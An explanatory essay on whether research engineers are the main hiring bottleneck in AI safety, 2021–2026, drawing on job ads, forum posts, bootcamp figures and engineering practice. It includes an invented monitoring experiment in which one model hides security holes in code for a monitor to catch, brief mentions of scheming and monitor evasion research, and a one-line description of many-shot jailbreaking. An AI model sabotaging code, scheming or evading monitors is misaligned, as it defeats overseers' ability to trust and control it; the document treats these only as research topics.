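# Research engineers as a hiring bottleneck in AI safety, 2021 to 2026

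## What a research engineer does, and what a hiring bottleneck is

In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, a research engineer builds the software for machine-learning experiments, runs them, and often helps choose them. Since 2021, organisations in the field have repeatedly named strong research engineers among their scarcest hires. A hiring bottleneck is the kind of worker whose absence most limits how much an organisation can do. Saying that engineers are the bottleneck is therefore a stronger claim than saying that good ones are hard to find, and much stronger than saying that a post is open, but employers seldom distinguish between these claims.

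### Who employs them

Some research engineers work on safety teams at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, works on existential risks from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) The team develops ways to train models to behave as their developers intend, and defences in case a model in use does not. Anthropic's Alignment Science team runs experiments on how to understand and steer powerful models. Some of these use what Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* calls "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault. Lab teams have access to the newest models and large amounts of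 computing power, both of which outsiders mostly lack.

The independent organisations are smaller. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, works largely on AI control, which Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff* describes as improving safety "despite intentional subversion" by the model. METR, also a Berkeley non-profit, measures what AI systems can do on their own and how well they can evade monitoring, as METR's *Careers* explains. In 2026 it also began to place researchers inside frontier labs to investigate incidents. Apollo Research, in London, tests models for scheming, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while covertly working against them. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but commits to a public purpose, though accounts of the field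 usually list it with the non-profits. MATS, a fellowship programme, places new AI safety researchers with mentors and interviews employers about whom they need.

### One experiment, from question to result

Suppose a team wants to know how often one language model can catch security holes that another has deliberately hidden in the programs it writes. The second model, the monitor, reads each program and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 100. This example and its numbers are invented, but such work is ordinary. Anthropic's list of typical projects includes training models to subvert its own safety techniques, to see how well the techniques work.

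A research scientist is hired mainly to choose questions like this one and design studies to answer them. The scientist also decides in advance what will count as an answer. Here, the answer is the share of sabotaged programs that the monitor flags when the team sets its alarm to go off for one in a hundred honest programs. The limit on false alarms matters because a monitor that flagged every program would catch all the sabotage but be useless.

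The research engineer then prepares 500 programming tasks, each with an honest solution and a sabotaged one. Someone has to check that every sabotaged program passes the ordinary tests and still contains a hole that an attacker could use. It also helps to know how people do on the same tasks, because if skilled programmers cannot find the holes either, a low score for the monitor may reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than a weakness in the monitor. In an early job advertisement, from when it had about twelve technical staff, METR asked its engineers and scientists to design test tasks and validate them against the performance of human volunteers.

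Next the engineer sends all 1,000 programs to the monitor and stores its responses. Some requests fail and some answers break off halfway. Unless the code checks for this, it may record a missing answer as a suspicion score of zero, and the monitor will look worse than it is. Other studies would train a model at this point instead of querying one, which takes longer and can go wrong in more ways.

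To compute the score, the engineer raises the alarm level until only five of the 500 honest programs set it off, then counts the sabotaged programs above that level, which come to 470, or 94%.

That is suspiciously good. The engineer reads a few dozen of the programs and finds that the model that wrote the sabotaged ones often left a comment in the code explaining the hole, so the monitor only had to read the comment. The engineer strips the comments from all 1,000 programs, including the honest ones, recalibrates the alarm level and runs everything again. This time the monitor catches 305 of the 500 sabotaged programs, or 61%. The standard error is the square root of 0.61 × 0.39 / 500, about 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 57% and 65%. Even that range is too narrow, because the alarm level depends on only five honest programs. A careful engineer would generate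 a few thousand more before anyone wrote up the result.

Without this last habit, an engineer with all the other skills above would have quickly produced a paper that wrongly relied on the 94%. Employers ask for the habit explicitly. In its advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), Apollo seeks people who can spot alternative explanations for a finding and test them, "to avoid overinterpreting results". The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wants its research engineers to be comfortable setting up, launching and debugging experiments.

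A research manager runs researchers' projects and supports their work without necessarily setting the research direction. In *About my Job*, a MATS research manager who worked in London in 2025 describes half-hour weekly meetings with each fellow to go over results, plan the next experiments and look for flaws in the plan. Guidance on the research itself came mainly from the fellow's mentor. The same manager warns that a lot of support and too little criticism early in a project can leave a fellow "running uninformative experiments". In the invented study, the research manager asks in the second week whether anyone has read the programs, gets the computing budget approved, and notices that the engineer and the scientist have different ideas of when the project ends. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) calls for two to five years' experience in some mix of managing, mentoring, policy work and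 technical research, and lists machine-learning engineering only as desirable.

### Why job titles are a poor guide

The division of labour in that example is cleaner than in most real teams. According to *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a short guide to the two jobs, the scientist, loosely speaking, supplies original ideas and the engineer sets up and runs the experiments for them, but on some teams there is no difference. AI safety employers tend not to distinguish between the two. Anthropic has said that it draws no hard line between researchers and engineers. Apollo chooses between the titles based on a candidate's strengths and preference. Google DeepMind's safety team thinks of its posts as "member of technical staff", with some closer to an engineer's job and others closer to a scientist's, and expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers too. The research engineer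 title still appears in official postings, however. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), posted in July, required at least three years' experience in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research.

Engineer vacancies are hard to count because an organisation that lacks people for the middle of the experiment, from the data to the second run, may advertise for an engineer, a scientist or a member of technical staff. By 2026, METR had merged its applications for research engineers, research scientists and leaders of research streams into a single post (METR, 2026). The description of the work is more informative than the title. METR was hiring mainly for the group that runs its evaluations, and wanted skill in research execution and software engineering much more than in research science. MATS sorts researchers into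 three types of its own, which don't match the usual titles.

### Three claims that sound alike

A claim that employers are short of engineers can mean three things. It can mean that engineering posts take longer to fill than any others, or more often end without a hire. It can mean that engineers came up most often when many employers were asked what they need. Or it can mean that one more engineer would add more to an employer's work than one more hire of any other kind, which is the only sense in which engineers are the bottleneck.

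An invented field of ten similar organisations shows how far the three can drift apart.

| Kind of worker | Employers that name the need | Usual time to fill a post | Extra studies a year from one more hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | 8 of 10 | 3 months | 2 |
| Research manager | 4 of 10 | 5 months | 4 |
| Security specialist | 2 of 10 | 11 months | 1 |

Nearly every organisation here runs experiments and wants to run more, so eight of the ten mention engineers. Security specialists are the hardest to hire, because there are few of them and banks pay them well, but most of the research can continue without another one. Another research manager would add the most. Each organisation has eight junior researchers with one project each, but its only manager can supervise just four of them, so the other four projects stall until it hires a second manager. A survey of this field would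 correctly show that engineers are the most commonly named need, even though the shortage of managers is what holds the field back and security posts stay empty the longest.

A shortage of managers limited how fast FAR.AI, a research non-profit that had grown to twelve full-time staff, could hire research engineers. In *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*, it invited engineers to get in touch but said that it was interviewing only exceptional candidates for the time being, and would hire faster once it had "onboarded additional management capacity". It also said it wanted to stay "small and nimble", so management capacity may not have been the only reason for hiring slowly.

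The marginal value of a hire also changes as a team grows. In early 2025 Shah wrote for Google DeepMind that, for increases below 25%, adding a given percentage of people would do about ten times as much good as adding the same percentage of computing power. Above 25%, if the growth came quickly enough, an extra person could do net harm. Few employers have put a number on marginal value, but this one is a single team leader's estimate for a team with access to Google's computers. It also compares people with computing power, not engineers with scientists or managers. The team meant to hire more engineers in its first batch that year but expected later hiring to be more evenly split.

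### What each kind of evidence can show

Employers' actions are better evidence than their statements. The best sign that a kind of worker is hard to find is a funded post that stays open for most of a year at a salary the employer has already raised. Even then, the post may be open because the employer set a very high bar, and outsiders rarely learn how many candidates it turned down. Pay is also hard to interpret. METR's early advertisement offered $158,000 to $276,000 a year, and its merged research post of 2026 offered about $286,000 to $503,000. Growing scarcity could explain the rise, but so could a bigger budget, a search for more senior people, or the need to keep up with salaries at the labs, which METR says it competes with. METR's pay also does not show clearly which workers it needs most, since in 2026 it advertised for a cloud infrastructure engineer at the same minimum salary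 as the research post. MATS offers research managers less, $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley, but this does not prove that managers are easier to find, because MATS is a different employer with a different budget. A long vacancy is also weak evidence of marginal value, as the example of the security specialists in the invented field shows.

Anonymous interviews with employers come next. An employer whose name will not appear has little to gain from flattering applicants and can admit to things it would leave out of a public post, such as a failed hire or a shortage of people to supervise new staff. An interviewer can also ask every employer the same questions. But the interviews usually produce only a count of how many employers named each need, which supports the claim about frequency and doesn't settle the other two unless the interviewer asked about them directly. The results also depend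 on which employers were interviewed, which categories they were offered, and the interviewer's position. MATS, for example, trains the kind of people whose scarcity it measures.

Signed posts by staff are weaker evidence of scarcity than interviews, but they often explain the reasons better. A team leader can explain what an extra person would do and which kind of person the team wants soonest. In April 2022 Redwood Research listed its open roles in the order it wanted applications. A generalist for Redwood and its shared office came first, and research and engineering staff came second. Employers rarely give such a ranking, but Redwood warned that the order might change within a month. A wish for more applications may also only mean that few had come in so far.

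Job advertisements provide the most information about the work and the least about scarcity. They are good evidence of the skills an employer wants and what it will pay, but an advertisement on its own does not establish that there is a job. METR, for example, keeps a form for general expressions of interest, open to engineers among others. It describes the form as "more of a candidate roster" that it consults on occasion, and directs people who want work now to its actual openings.

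Public posts and advertisements are also biased, because they are written to attract applicants. Missing a good candidate is far worse for an employer than reading another application, and METR says outright that it would rather have the larger pool. Telling engineers that they are badly needed is an easy way to get one. Shah's sentence "By far our biggest resource bottleneck is people" appears in the part of Google DeepMind's 2025 post on why one should join, followed by the assurance that new hires could expect to make a significant difference. He may well have been right, and he was in a better position to know than anyone outside the team, but he would have had a reason to write it in any year in which he was hiring. An offer of money is stronger evidence of a shortage. METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, from December 2025, offered a $21,000 bonus to anyone who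 referred a successful candidate. An employer with plenty of suitable applicants would have little reason to pay that, although the bonus covered both engineers and scientists, so it doesn't show which METR found harder to get.

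## The first appeals for engineers, 2021 to 2022

In early 2018, the usual advice to anyone wanting to work on AI safety was to become a researcher, normally through a doctorate. That March, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers meant to do good, interviewed Jan Leike of DeepMind. Its summary of his advice on joining him as a research scientist was to take the harder courses in computer science and mathematics, publish a paper before applying for a doctorate, find a supervisor with a lot of time, and go to the top conferences. Its *AI safety researcher career review* also gave a doctorate as the first step, but noted that some people got in without one.

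In November 2018, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) described a quicker way into AI safety work through a long interview with Daniel Ziegler, the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, and Catherine Olsson, a research software engineer at Google Brain. Ziegler had dropped out of a doctorate at Stanford, spent six weeks reading papers and reimplementing their algorithms, and got the job. Olsson wrote a guide to go with the interview, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). It estimated that people who could already pass a Google software engineering interview would need 200 hours or more to learn to build and debug machine-learning algorithms. She wrote that some safety teams wanted a growing number of engineers, and she listed openings at OpenAI, DeepMind and several smaller organisations.

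Neither Ziegler nor Olsson thought engineers were the scarcest hires. Ziegler said his team could certainly use more engineering effort, and that without him it would have had one fewer engineer for at least half a year. But he thought the same was true, "probably even more so", of people who could bring their own research agenda. Olsson said there was also a need for people who were both technically competent and good managers. By Ziegler's account, an engineer is most useful to a team that has more ideas than it can test. He built and tested other people's ideas, which freed two of the team's research scientists, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, to think about the overall design of their methods.

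Christiano used the word "bottlenecked" about a year before Anthropic did, in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, an autumn 2020 advertisement for his team at OpenAI. He wrote that the team had the money, the problems and a research plan, but lacked "excellent researchers and engineers who are excited to work on alignment". Despite this bottleneck, the team of seven planned to add only one or two people in the following months.

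### Jones's argument

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, went further in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, which he posted on two discussion forums in November 2021. He wrote that Anthropic would always like more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety work. This is a claim about marginal value, and Jones gave an argument for it.

Jones began with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in May 2020. It might already have some of the faults that people feared in future systems, and a fix that worked on it might help with its successors. People in AI safety were already running experiments before GPT-3, not only predicting what might go wrong. Ziegler was running them daily in 2018, and before he arrived his team had taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by asking people, a few hundred times, which of two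 attempts looked better. But Ziegler called such work toy tasks and hoped to move on to language. Christiano thought GPT-3 was similar enough to the systems he worried about that his team could study the main problems without "speculative analogies". GPT-3 therefore made experiments far more relevant, which was enough to support the rest of Jones's argument.

Jones also wrote that experiments on a large model need custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines. A researcher can no longer write a rough prototype and hand it to an engineer to tidy up, because the prototype itself now takes serious engineering. As anecdotal evidence, he said that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and that one of Anthropic's most purely research-focused staff had spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call one another.

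How far this holds depends on the employer. At OpenAI, Christiano's team needed code that could handle very large language models and assign work to about 70 people who supplied training data, but one to three people maintained most of it. DeepMind had two alignment teams in 2022. One worked with the company's largest language models and valued experience with high-performance computing or with code shared by many developers. The other ran many small projects, often on smaller models that were less of an engineering challenge. Jones's employer probably needed engineers more than almost any other, because it had started only in the year Jones wrote, planned to study very large models, and had to build most of its tools from scratch.

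Jones then said that few people in AI safety had invested in this skill before about mid-2020, and that this showed in Anthropic's recruitment. A reader found this odd, since most people at the effective altruism meetups he went to in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers, and AI safety drew many of its recruits from that movement. Jones gave three reasons. Many engineers did not know that anyone wanted them. Many lacked the right experience, by which he meant numerical computing and distributed systems (software that runs across many machines at once) more than machine learning. And Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers". He told another reader that someone who already had the mathematics could pick up enough machine learning in a few months of full-time work. He was therefore describing a shortage of exceptional programmers, which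 could exist even in a field with many ordinary ones.

Jones also asked for "aligned" engineers, meaning people who share the worry about advanced AI. One reader wondered why Anthropic needed that when plenty of talented people without the worry would want to work there. Requiring it would make the pool of candidates much smaller. Jones listed concern about AI safety as a nice-to-have trait, and several of his colleagues had only one of the traits on that list or none, but he also expected a good answer when he asked engineers he met about AI and the future.

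All this implies that good engineers were scarce, but not that their scarcity was what held the work back most. That also depends on how many worthwhile ideas were waiting for someone to test them and whether anyone had time to supervise new staff. Jones gave no figures for either, and he didn't report how many jobs were open or for how long. His view carries some weight because he could see what his colleagues were waiting for, but he was also recruiting. Six days later, in a message to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), he called the post "a long-form pitch for the role".

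Some of the shortage may have come from good engineers applying for the wrong jobs. Jones thought many of them expected research organisations to have engineers clean up other people's code, so they applied for research roles instead, where employers judged them on their weaker skills and they did badly. One reader, whom Anthropic had rejected for a research role five minutes earlier, said he would take Jones's post as the explanation.

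### The pull request test

Jones suggested that readers judge themselves by whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it. Engineers submit such a change as a pull request, a proposed edit that the library's maintainers review before they accept it. Jones said that anyone who could write a substantial pull request should expect the major safety labs to want an interview that day. He liked the test because it was close to the work he and his colleagues did every day. He told Women in Machine Learning that all of Anthropic's research came down to pull requests of this sort.

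The test mostly measures codebase fluency, the ability to find one's way in a large body of existing code and change it safely. It does not measure whether someone would distrust a result that looks too good, which Apollo asked for in its 2025 advertisement. One reader pointed out that a person has to know a library well before thinking of anything worth adding to it, and suggested that the labs publish a few hard practice problems instead. Another objected to the word "great", which Jones used throughout without defining. Jones replied that he had kept it broad on purpose. He and several other engineers had tried hard to define great software engineering and had found that their definitions missed the point, since much of the skill is tacit. That may well be true, but without a definition an outsider cannot count how many people qualify as great, and so cannot check how short the supply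 was.

### Did other employers agree?

Jones reported that he had spoken to several other safety organisations that felt the same, but he did not name them. His post ends with a list of places to apply, which may not be the organisations he spoke to. The list has also changed since. It now includes Apollo, which did not exist in 2021, and no longer includes Cohere, a language model company discussed in the early replies.

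A Cohere employee, speaking personally and not for the company, supported Jones. Cohere was rapidly expanding its safety team, in both engineering and product work, and the employee called technical talent of the kind Jones described one of its major bottlenecks. That is a weaker claim than Jones's, since a company can have several major bottlenecks. The work was also somewhat different, because Cohere's team mainly wanted to make the models the company was already selling as safe as possible. Another reader, after looking at the company's website, doubted that it gave much thought to extreme risks.

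Redwood Research published a list of openings six days after Jones's post. Its ranking of openings in April 2022 put the generalist role first, even though its situation fits Jones's argument well. Nate Thomas, its chief executive, described a plan to collect project ideas from researchers across the field and then hire researchers and engineers to carry them out. An organisation that gets its ideas from outside should run short of people to execute them before it runs short of ideas.

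In May 2022, DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) advertised for research scientists, research engineers, software engineers and cognitive scientists, without ranking any role above the others. It said that the lines between the jobs were blurry and that it wanted people who were outstanding in some mix of skills, whether that meant a record of papers or a talent for building large, maintainable programs. Research engineers could propose and lead projects, and one had recently been the last author on a paper, a position that usually goes to the person who led the work. DeepMind thought that people overestimated what it was looking for, which suggests that it was missing applicants it wanted. But Rohin Shah told one candidate that the team got so many applications that it had to screen out people with no interest in alignment before the interviews.

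In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying it thought the need for software engineers was even greater than in 2018, and pointed to Jones's post as an example. The note relied at least partly on Jones's post, so the two were not independent reports of a shortage, though someone who read both could easily have thought they were.

### Engineers who could not get in

Many of the engineers who answered Jones had already tried to enter the field. One self-taught programmer with a background in web development had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety. He felt that people in the field kept saying there was an emergency, but also that nobody could help unless they were among the top 1% of programmers and free to live in the Bay Area.

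Location came up repeatedly. A reader in Ukraine would have applied if Anthropic had hired remotely, and an experienced engineer raising a child could only work part-time from home. Anthropic wanted staff in San Francisco for at least a quarter of each month. Jones admitted that the rule "certainly loses us some talent" but said the company thought the benefit to its culture was worth the loss, at least for the time being. DeepMind, in London, also refused remote work. Shah agreed that this lost it a lot of potential candidates, but thought people were more productive when they worked together in person.

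These choices were reasonable, but they suggest that the shortage of engineers was not stopping the work altogether. The employers wanted engineers, but they would rather leave a post empty than fill it with someone in another city. If the work could not have continued without more engineers, they would probably have made the location rule one of the first requirements to drop.

Another reader criticised the question about AI and the future. He argued that asking it in an interview would favour people who speak well, and that candidates could rehearse for it. He added that technology companies with better hiring methods would already have rejected the good talkers who could not code, who would then apply to the safety labs. Jones replied that the question was meant only for engineers to ask themselves, and he declined to discuss how Anthropic ran its interviews. If the critic was right, an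 employer using such interviews could see many plausible candidates, hire few who could do the job, and overestimate how rare good engineers are. Nothing in the exchange shows that this happened at Anthropic.

### Five hundred applicants for thirty places

Three weeks before Jones's post, Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in the same shared office in Berkeley, had announced a free course in modern machine-learning engineering. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Habryka and Buck (2021) offered about 20 people three weeks of teaching in January 2022, with travel, housing and food paid. (Buck is Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer.) Participants would rebuild GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, from its basic parts, then train similar models and analyse the results.

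About 500 people applied. Redwood had not expected so many and made room for 30, but it still had to turn away many applicants it thought promising and competent. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, a forum post of June 2022, estimated that 100 to 200 people were doing technical safety research full-time. If that rough estimate is right, this one short course drew at least two and a half times as many applicants as the field had full-time researchers.

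This only appears to contradict Jones, because a free three-week course in January suits many people who could not or would not take a job. Buck and Nadeau (2022) reported in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* that about two thirds of the 28 participants were students who were not available for immediate employment. That leaves about nine who could have started work. Redwood offered jobs to four participants, and three accepted. If all four were among those nine, Redwood made offers to nearly half of the participants it could have hired. It also hired three of the teaching assistants.

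Nobody published the same facts about the roughly 470 applicants Redwood turned away, but invented numbers can illustrate how a large pool of applicants might yield few candidates. Suppose a third of the 500 were free to take a job, as among the participants, and half of those would move to the employer's city. That leaves about 83 people. If one in twenty of them could pass Jones's test, there would be four candidates. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood and Cohere were all hiring for safety work at some point between autumn 2020 and spring 2022, so four strong engineers would have been too few, though each employer would still have had dozens of applications to read. If one in five could pass, there would be about 17 candidates and much less of a shortage. The result depends mainly on the pass rate, which no one outside the employers knew.

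Training more engineers to ease the shortage took up the time of those already in the field. Habryka and Buck had promised that engineers from alignment organisations would teach the course, which would take them away from their experiments. To get around this, some would-be participants proposed a remote version in which people would teach themselves from Redwood's curriculum and help one another, and one of them set up a chat server for it. As of July 2022, Redwood had not released the full course materials to the public.

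For the second course, in August 2022, Redwood planned about 40 places and expected half the participants to be professionals. This would have helped with availability, since by Buck and Nadeau's account so many of the first group had been students. It would have done little for the scarcity that Jones described, because the course taught machine learning to people who were already strong programmers, and he thought a strong programmer could pick that up in a few months anyway.

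### Ought's case for product builders

In November 2022 Ought, a research organisation that built an AI research assistant called Elicit, echoed Jones's title by arguing that AI safety needed great product builders as well as great engineers. The term covered web developers, designers, product managers and founders. Ought argued that researchers now had concrete ideas for building AI more safely and that someone had to turn these into systems people could use, which is much closer to ordinary product development than to research.

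Ought's examples came from its own work. It wanted AI systems to answer hard questions in many small steps that a person can inspect, and it had released a tool for displaying those steps. A single answer can produce a large, tangled diagram with a lot of text at every point, so someone has to design a screen that shows the overall shape and lets users reach the details. A good interface developer can do this without knowing machine learning. Product managers had to decide how much of the system's reasoning to show when users mostly wanted a quick answer. Ought also lacked software to record every request its programs sent to a language model. With those records, it could later train a cheaper model to imitate a slow and expensive chain of steps, which was part of its plan for safer AI.

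Ought plausibly needed people for these jobs, which came from its having a product. Anthropic was building its own experimental software and wanted people who knew distributed systems, while Ought built largely on models that other companies ran and wanted people who could make the results easy to understand. Ought did not claim that product builders were harder to find than engineers, or that one more of them would do more good. It relied on 80,000 Hours for the general claim that talent was the main constraint on AI safety.

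## What employers mean by a strong research engineer

Jones would not define a great engineer, but Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has come close for his own line of work. His *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) lists what his strongest collaborators do well and gives each item a rough weight. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, split between how fast someone carries out an idea (45%) and whether it works (25%). Choosing what to work on counts for 20%, clear communication for 5%, and everything else, such as being a good teammate, for 5%. Perez meant the weights for experiments on language models, not for interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model. He cares most about execution in junior people because he usually sets the direction of their projects himself.

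Perez thinks most people could get good at most of this with 6 to 18 months of practice. He was still bad at implementing ideas quickly about six months after he started doing research. His view is more hopeful than Jones's search for "very, very good software engineers". If Perez is right, the supply of strong engineers depends largely on how many people get that practice. But his collaborators have a weekly meeting and get comments on their daily updates while they practise, and both take up the time of someone who is already strong.

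### Fast results and right results

Experiment velocity is how many trustworthy experimental results a person produces in a given time. Perez thinks a collaborator is doing very well if the two of them agree on an experiment one day and the collaborator tells him the next day whether it worked. To keep up that pace, he recommends starting an experiment in the evening, reading the results in the morning, and spending the day choosing and building the next one. He tries to keep frequently repeated runs under about 16 hours, since longer ones don't fit this daily schedule.

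In a project of 50 working days, an engineer who takes one day to go from idea to result gets 50 results, while one who takes three days gets about 17. This difference matters most when nobody can tell in advance which idea will work. Perez says the one that works may be the fifth on the list or the twentieth. The faster engineer would finish testing the twentieth idea after 20 working days, but the slower one would need 60, which is longer than the project lasts.

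These totals include both right and wrong results. Suppose a useful finding takes five experiments, each building on the last, and one wrong result spoils the finding. The figures below are invented.

| Engineer | Days per result | Results in 50 days | Share of results that are wrong | Sound findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, does not check | 1 | 50 | 20% | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Slow, checks | 3 | 17 | 5% | 2.6 out of 3.3 |
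| Fast, spends half a day checking | 1.5 | 33 | 5% | 5.2 out of 6.7 |

If errors occur at random and a fifth of results are wrong, five results in a row are all correct 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If a twentieth are wrong, this rises to 77%. The first engineer therefore produces three times as many results as the second but only about a quarter more sound findings, along with nearly seven false ones that colleagues may rely on. Half a day of checking reduces the fast engineer's results by a third but increases the sound findings by more than half. In real projects, a strange later result often exposes an earlier mistake, so the damage would usually be smaller, but a strong engineer still has to be both fast and accurate.

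Much of Perez's speed comes from choosing quick, simple experiments. To find out whether a model can do something, he first sends it 10 to 100 messages by hand. Next he adds worked examples to the prompt, and then he has the model answer many times and keeps the best answer. He trains the model on examples only after trying these methods. He leaves reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score, until last because it takes the longest and needs the most complicated code.

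He also suggests cutting a large test down to 1,000 questions, or even 300. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points on 300 questions, compared with 1.6 points on 1,000. The 300-question test can detect an improvement of 15 points but not one of two points, so the engineer needs some idea of how large an effect to expect.

Quickly written code becomes a problem when a project grows. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (2025), Hughes and Perez describe a "de-risk mode" for finding out whether an idea is worth pursuing. They distinguish it from an "extended project mode", which adds tests and code review for work in which a bug could force an expensive rerun. Perez spends about three quarters of his time in de-risk mode. He used about 50 lines of code to try out many-shot jailbreaking, a way of getting a model to break its rules by filling the prompt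 with examples of a model doing so. Researchers usually do such work in notebooks, which let them run pieces of code in any order, so they can easily get a result that the same code would not give if run from top to bottom. Hughes and Perez say that moving the work into a proper codebase often catches such bugs.

A strong engineer has to know when to switch from quick code to careful code. Most ideas fail, so writing careful code for every idea wastes most of that work, but an engineer who never switches will eventually build a large study on a notebook that nobody can check.

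### Faults that leave the program running

Many programs stop with an error message when something goes wrong, but a program that trains a model can keep running on wrong numbers, because it mostly just adds and multiplies large tables of them. Training also hides some of the damage by adjusting the model to score as well as it can despite the fault. For example, if an engineer feeds in images with the brightness on the wrong scale, the model may still learn to recognise most of them. Its score will be lower, but nobody knows what it should have been. Andrej Karpathy, in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), warned that a badly configured network will usually "train but silently work a bit worse".

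One such fault delayed Matthew Rahtz by about two months. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), he describes rebuilding, as a side project, the method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People are shown pairs of short video clips and choose one from each pair. A network called the reward predictor learns from these choices to score each clip, and a second network, the agent, learns to behave in ways that earn high scores.

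Rahtz's agent would not learn. The reward predictor was an obvious place to look for the fault, but it was predicting the choices accurately, so he looked elsewhere. In a very simple test environment, he gave the system the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves, and training went much better. He was tempted to keep the change and move on, but he could not see why it helped so much. Then he realised that subtracting one frame from the next removes the background, which doesn't move. The background should not have caused trouble if his code had normalised the images properly, by rescaling the pixel values to a standard range. The code was also normalising the predicted rewards wrongly, which he noticed only when he looked closely at the rewards.

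The predictor's accuracy was a poor guide because it depended only on which of the two clips got the higher score. Scores of 0.001 and 0.002 rank two clips the same way as scores of 1 and 2. But an agent also learns from the size of its rewards, and it may learn almost nothing from very small ones.

When Rahtz corrected a mistake in another part of the predictor, training stopped working altogether, although the predictor was as accurate as before. He missed a different bug for several months because its only symptom was that the program processed slightly fewer frames per second as time went on. Settings he trusted succeeded in only one of three identical runs, so his first success with them had been partly luck. Getting the system to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the code, and the whole project took eight months instead of the three he had planned.

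Some of Rahtz's runs took ten hours, so he lost a day with each wrong guess about the cause of a problem. He made faster progress once he was willing to spend an hour, or occasionally several days, listing the possible causes and working out what evidence would distinguish them before he started another run. Karpathy also warned against a "fast and furious" approach and thought that patience and attention to detail correlated with success. Both were writing about training networks, often from scratch. Perez likes to have an experiment running almost all the time, but he mostly works with models that someone else has already trained, and he can often test an idea within minutes. An engineer who is excellent at Perez's kind of work may be too impatient for training networks.

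Perez also runs quick checks on training. When he trains a model to choose between two answers, he looks at its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If the trained model's loss on new questions is no lower than that, it predicts no better than a coin toss, and something is probably wrong. Before using reinforcement learning, he has the model write many answers and looks at the ones that score highest. If those answers are bad, he has found a fault in the scoring without training anything.

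An employer who wants a good debugger therefore wants someone who gets suspicious at the right moment. The engineer in the hypothetical monitoring study needed the same suspicion to see that 94% was too good, although in that case the fault raised the score. This quality is hard to judge from a list of publications or finished programs, because they seldom show which faults a person caught.

### Large codebases

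*The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes a different kind of problem, which Anthropic's interpretability team faced in scaling up a technique. The team published a study of a small model in October 2023, and in May 2024 it applied the same technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger. The technique trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes text. The autoencoder picks out features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to particular concepts. It found tens of millions of features in Sonnet.

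The training data must be shuffled, or the autoencoder may learn patterns that come only from the order of the examples. Shuffling was trivial at first because the data fit on a single graphics processor. By the time of its October 2023 study, the team had 100 billion data points of about one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

The team was then using a stopgap that divided the shuffling among many jobs. Each job read the entire dataset and wrote out only its share of the shuffled data. This was quick to program, but running a hundred jobs meant reading the dataset a hundred times. Shuffling took hours, then days as the data grew.

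The engineers found a better method in a blog post from Jane Street, a trading firm, and extended it. Each job now reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it, and deals it out into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together contain the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain the second hundredth, and so on. If a hundredth fits in one machine's memory, that machine shuffles it into its final order. Otherwise, the jobs deal it out again.

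In Anthropic's example, each job can hold 100 gigabytes. A hundredth of 100 terabytes is one terabyte, which is still too large. A second round of dealing reduces the pieces to ten gigabytes, and a third pass shuffles each of them in memory. The machines read the dataset three times, or 300 terabytes in all. With the same limit, the old method would have taken 1,000 jobs, each reading all 100 terabytes.

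The same post describes a second problem. For each of millions of features, the team wanted to display the text that activated it most strongly in a dataset of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). The examples for any one feature were scattered across the dataset, so a job could not easily read only the data it needed. The engineers added a step that goes through the data in order and copies the parts needed for each group of features into a separate file.

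Anthropic said that shuffling a large dataset is not a new problem and that better solutions than its own exist. Its engineers timed their solution well. They used the stopgap while unsure whether autoencoders would work, and replaced it once it was delaying research that had begun to succeed. Team members often switch between research and engineering, so the person who wanted the next experiment could be the one who made it possible.

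Anthropic told engineers it hoped to hire that it expected engineering to be "one of the major bottlenecks" to progress in interpretability. The team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. The shuffling problem makes it easy to believe that the research would have slowed without good engineers, but Anthropic did not say whether engineers were harder to find than managers.

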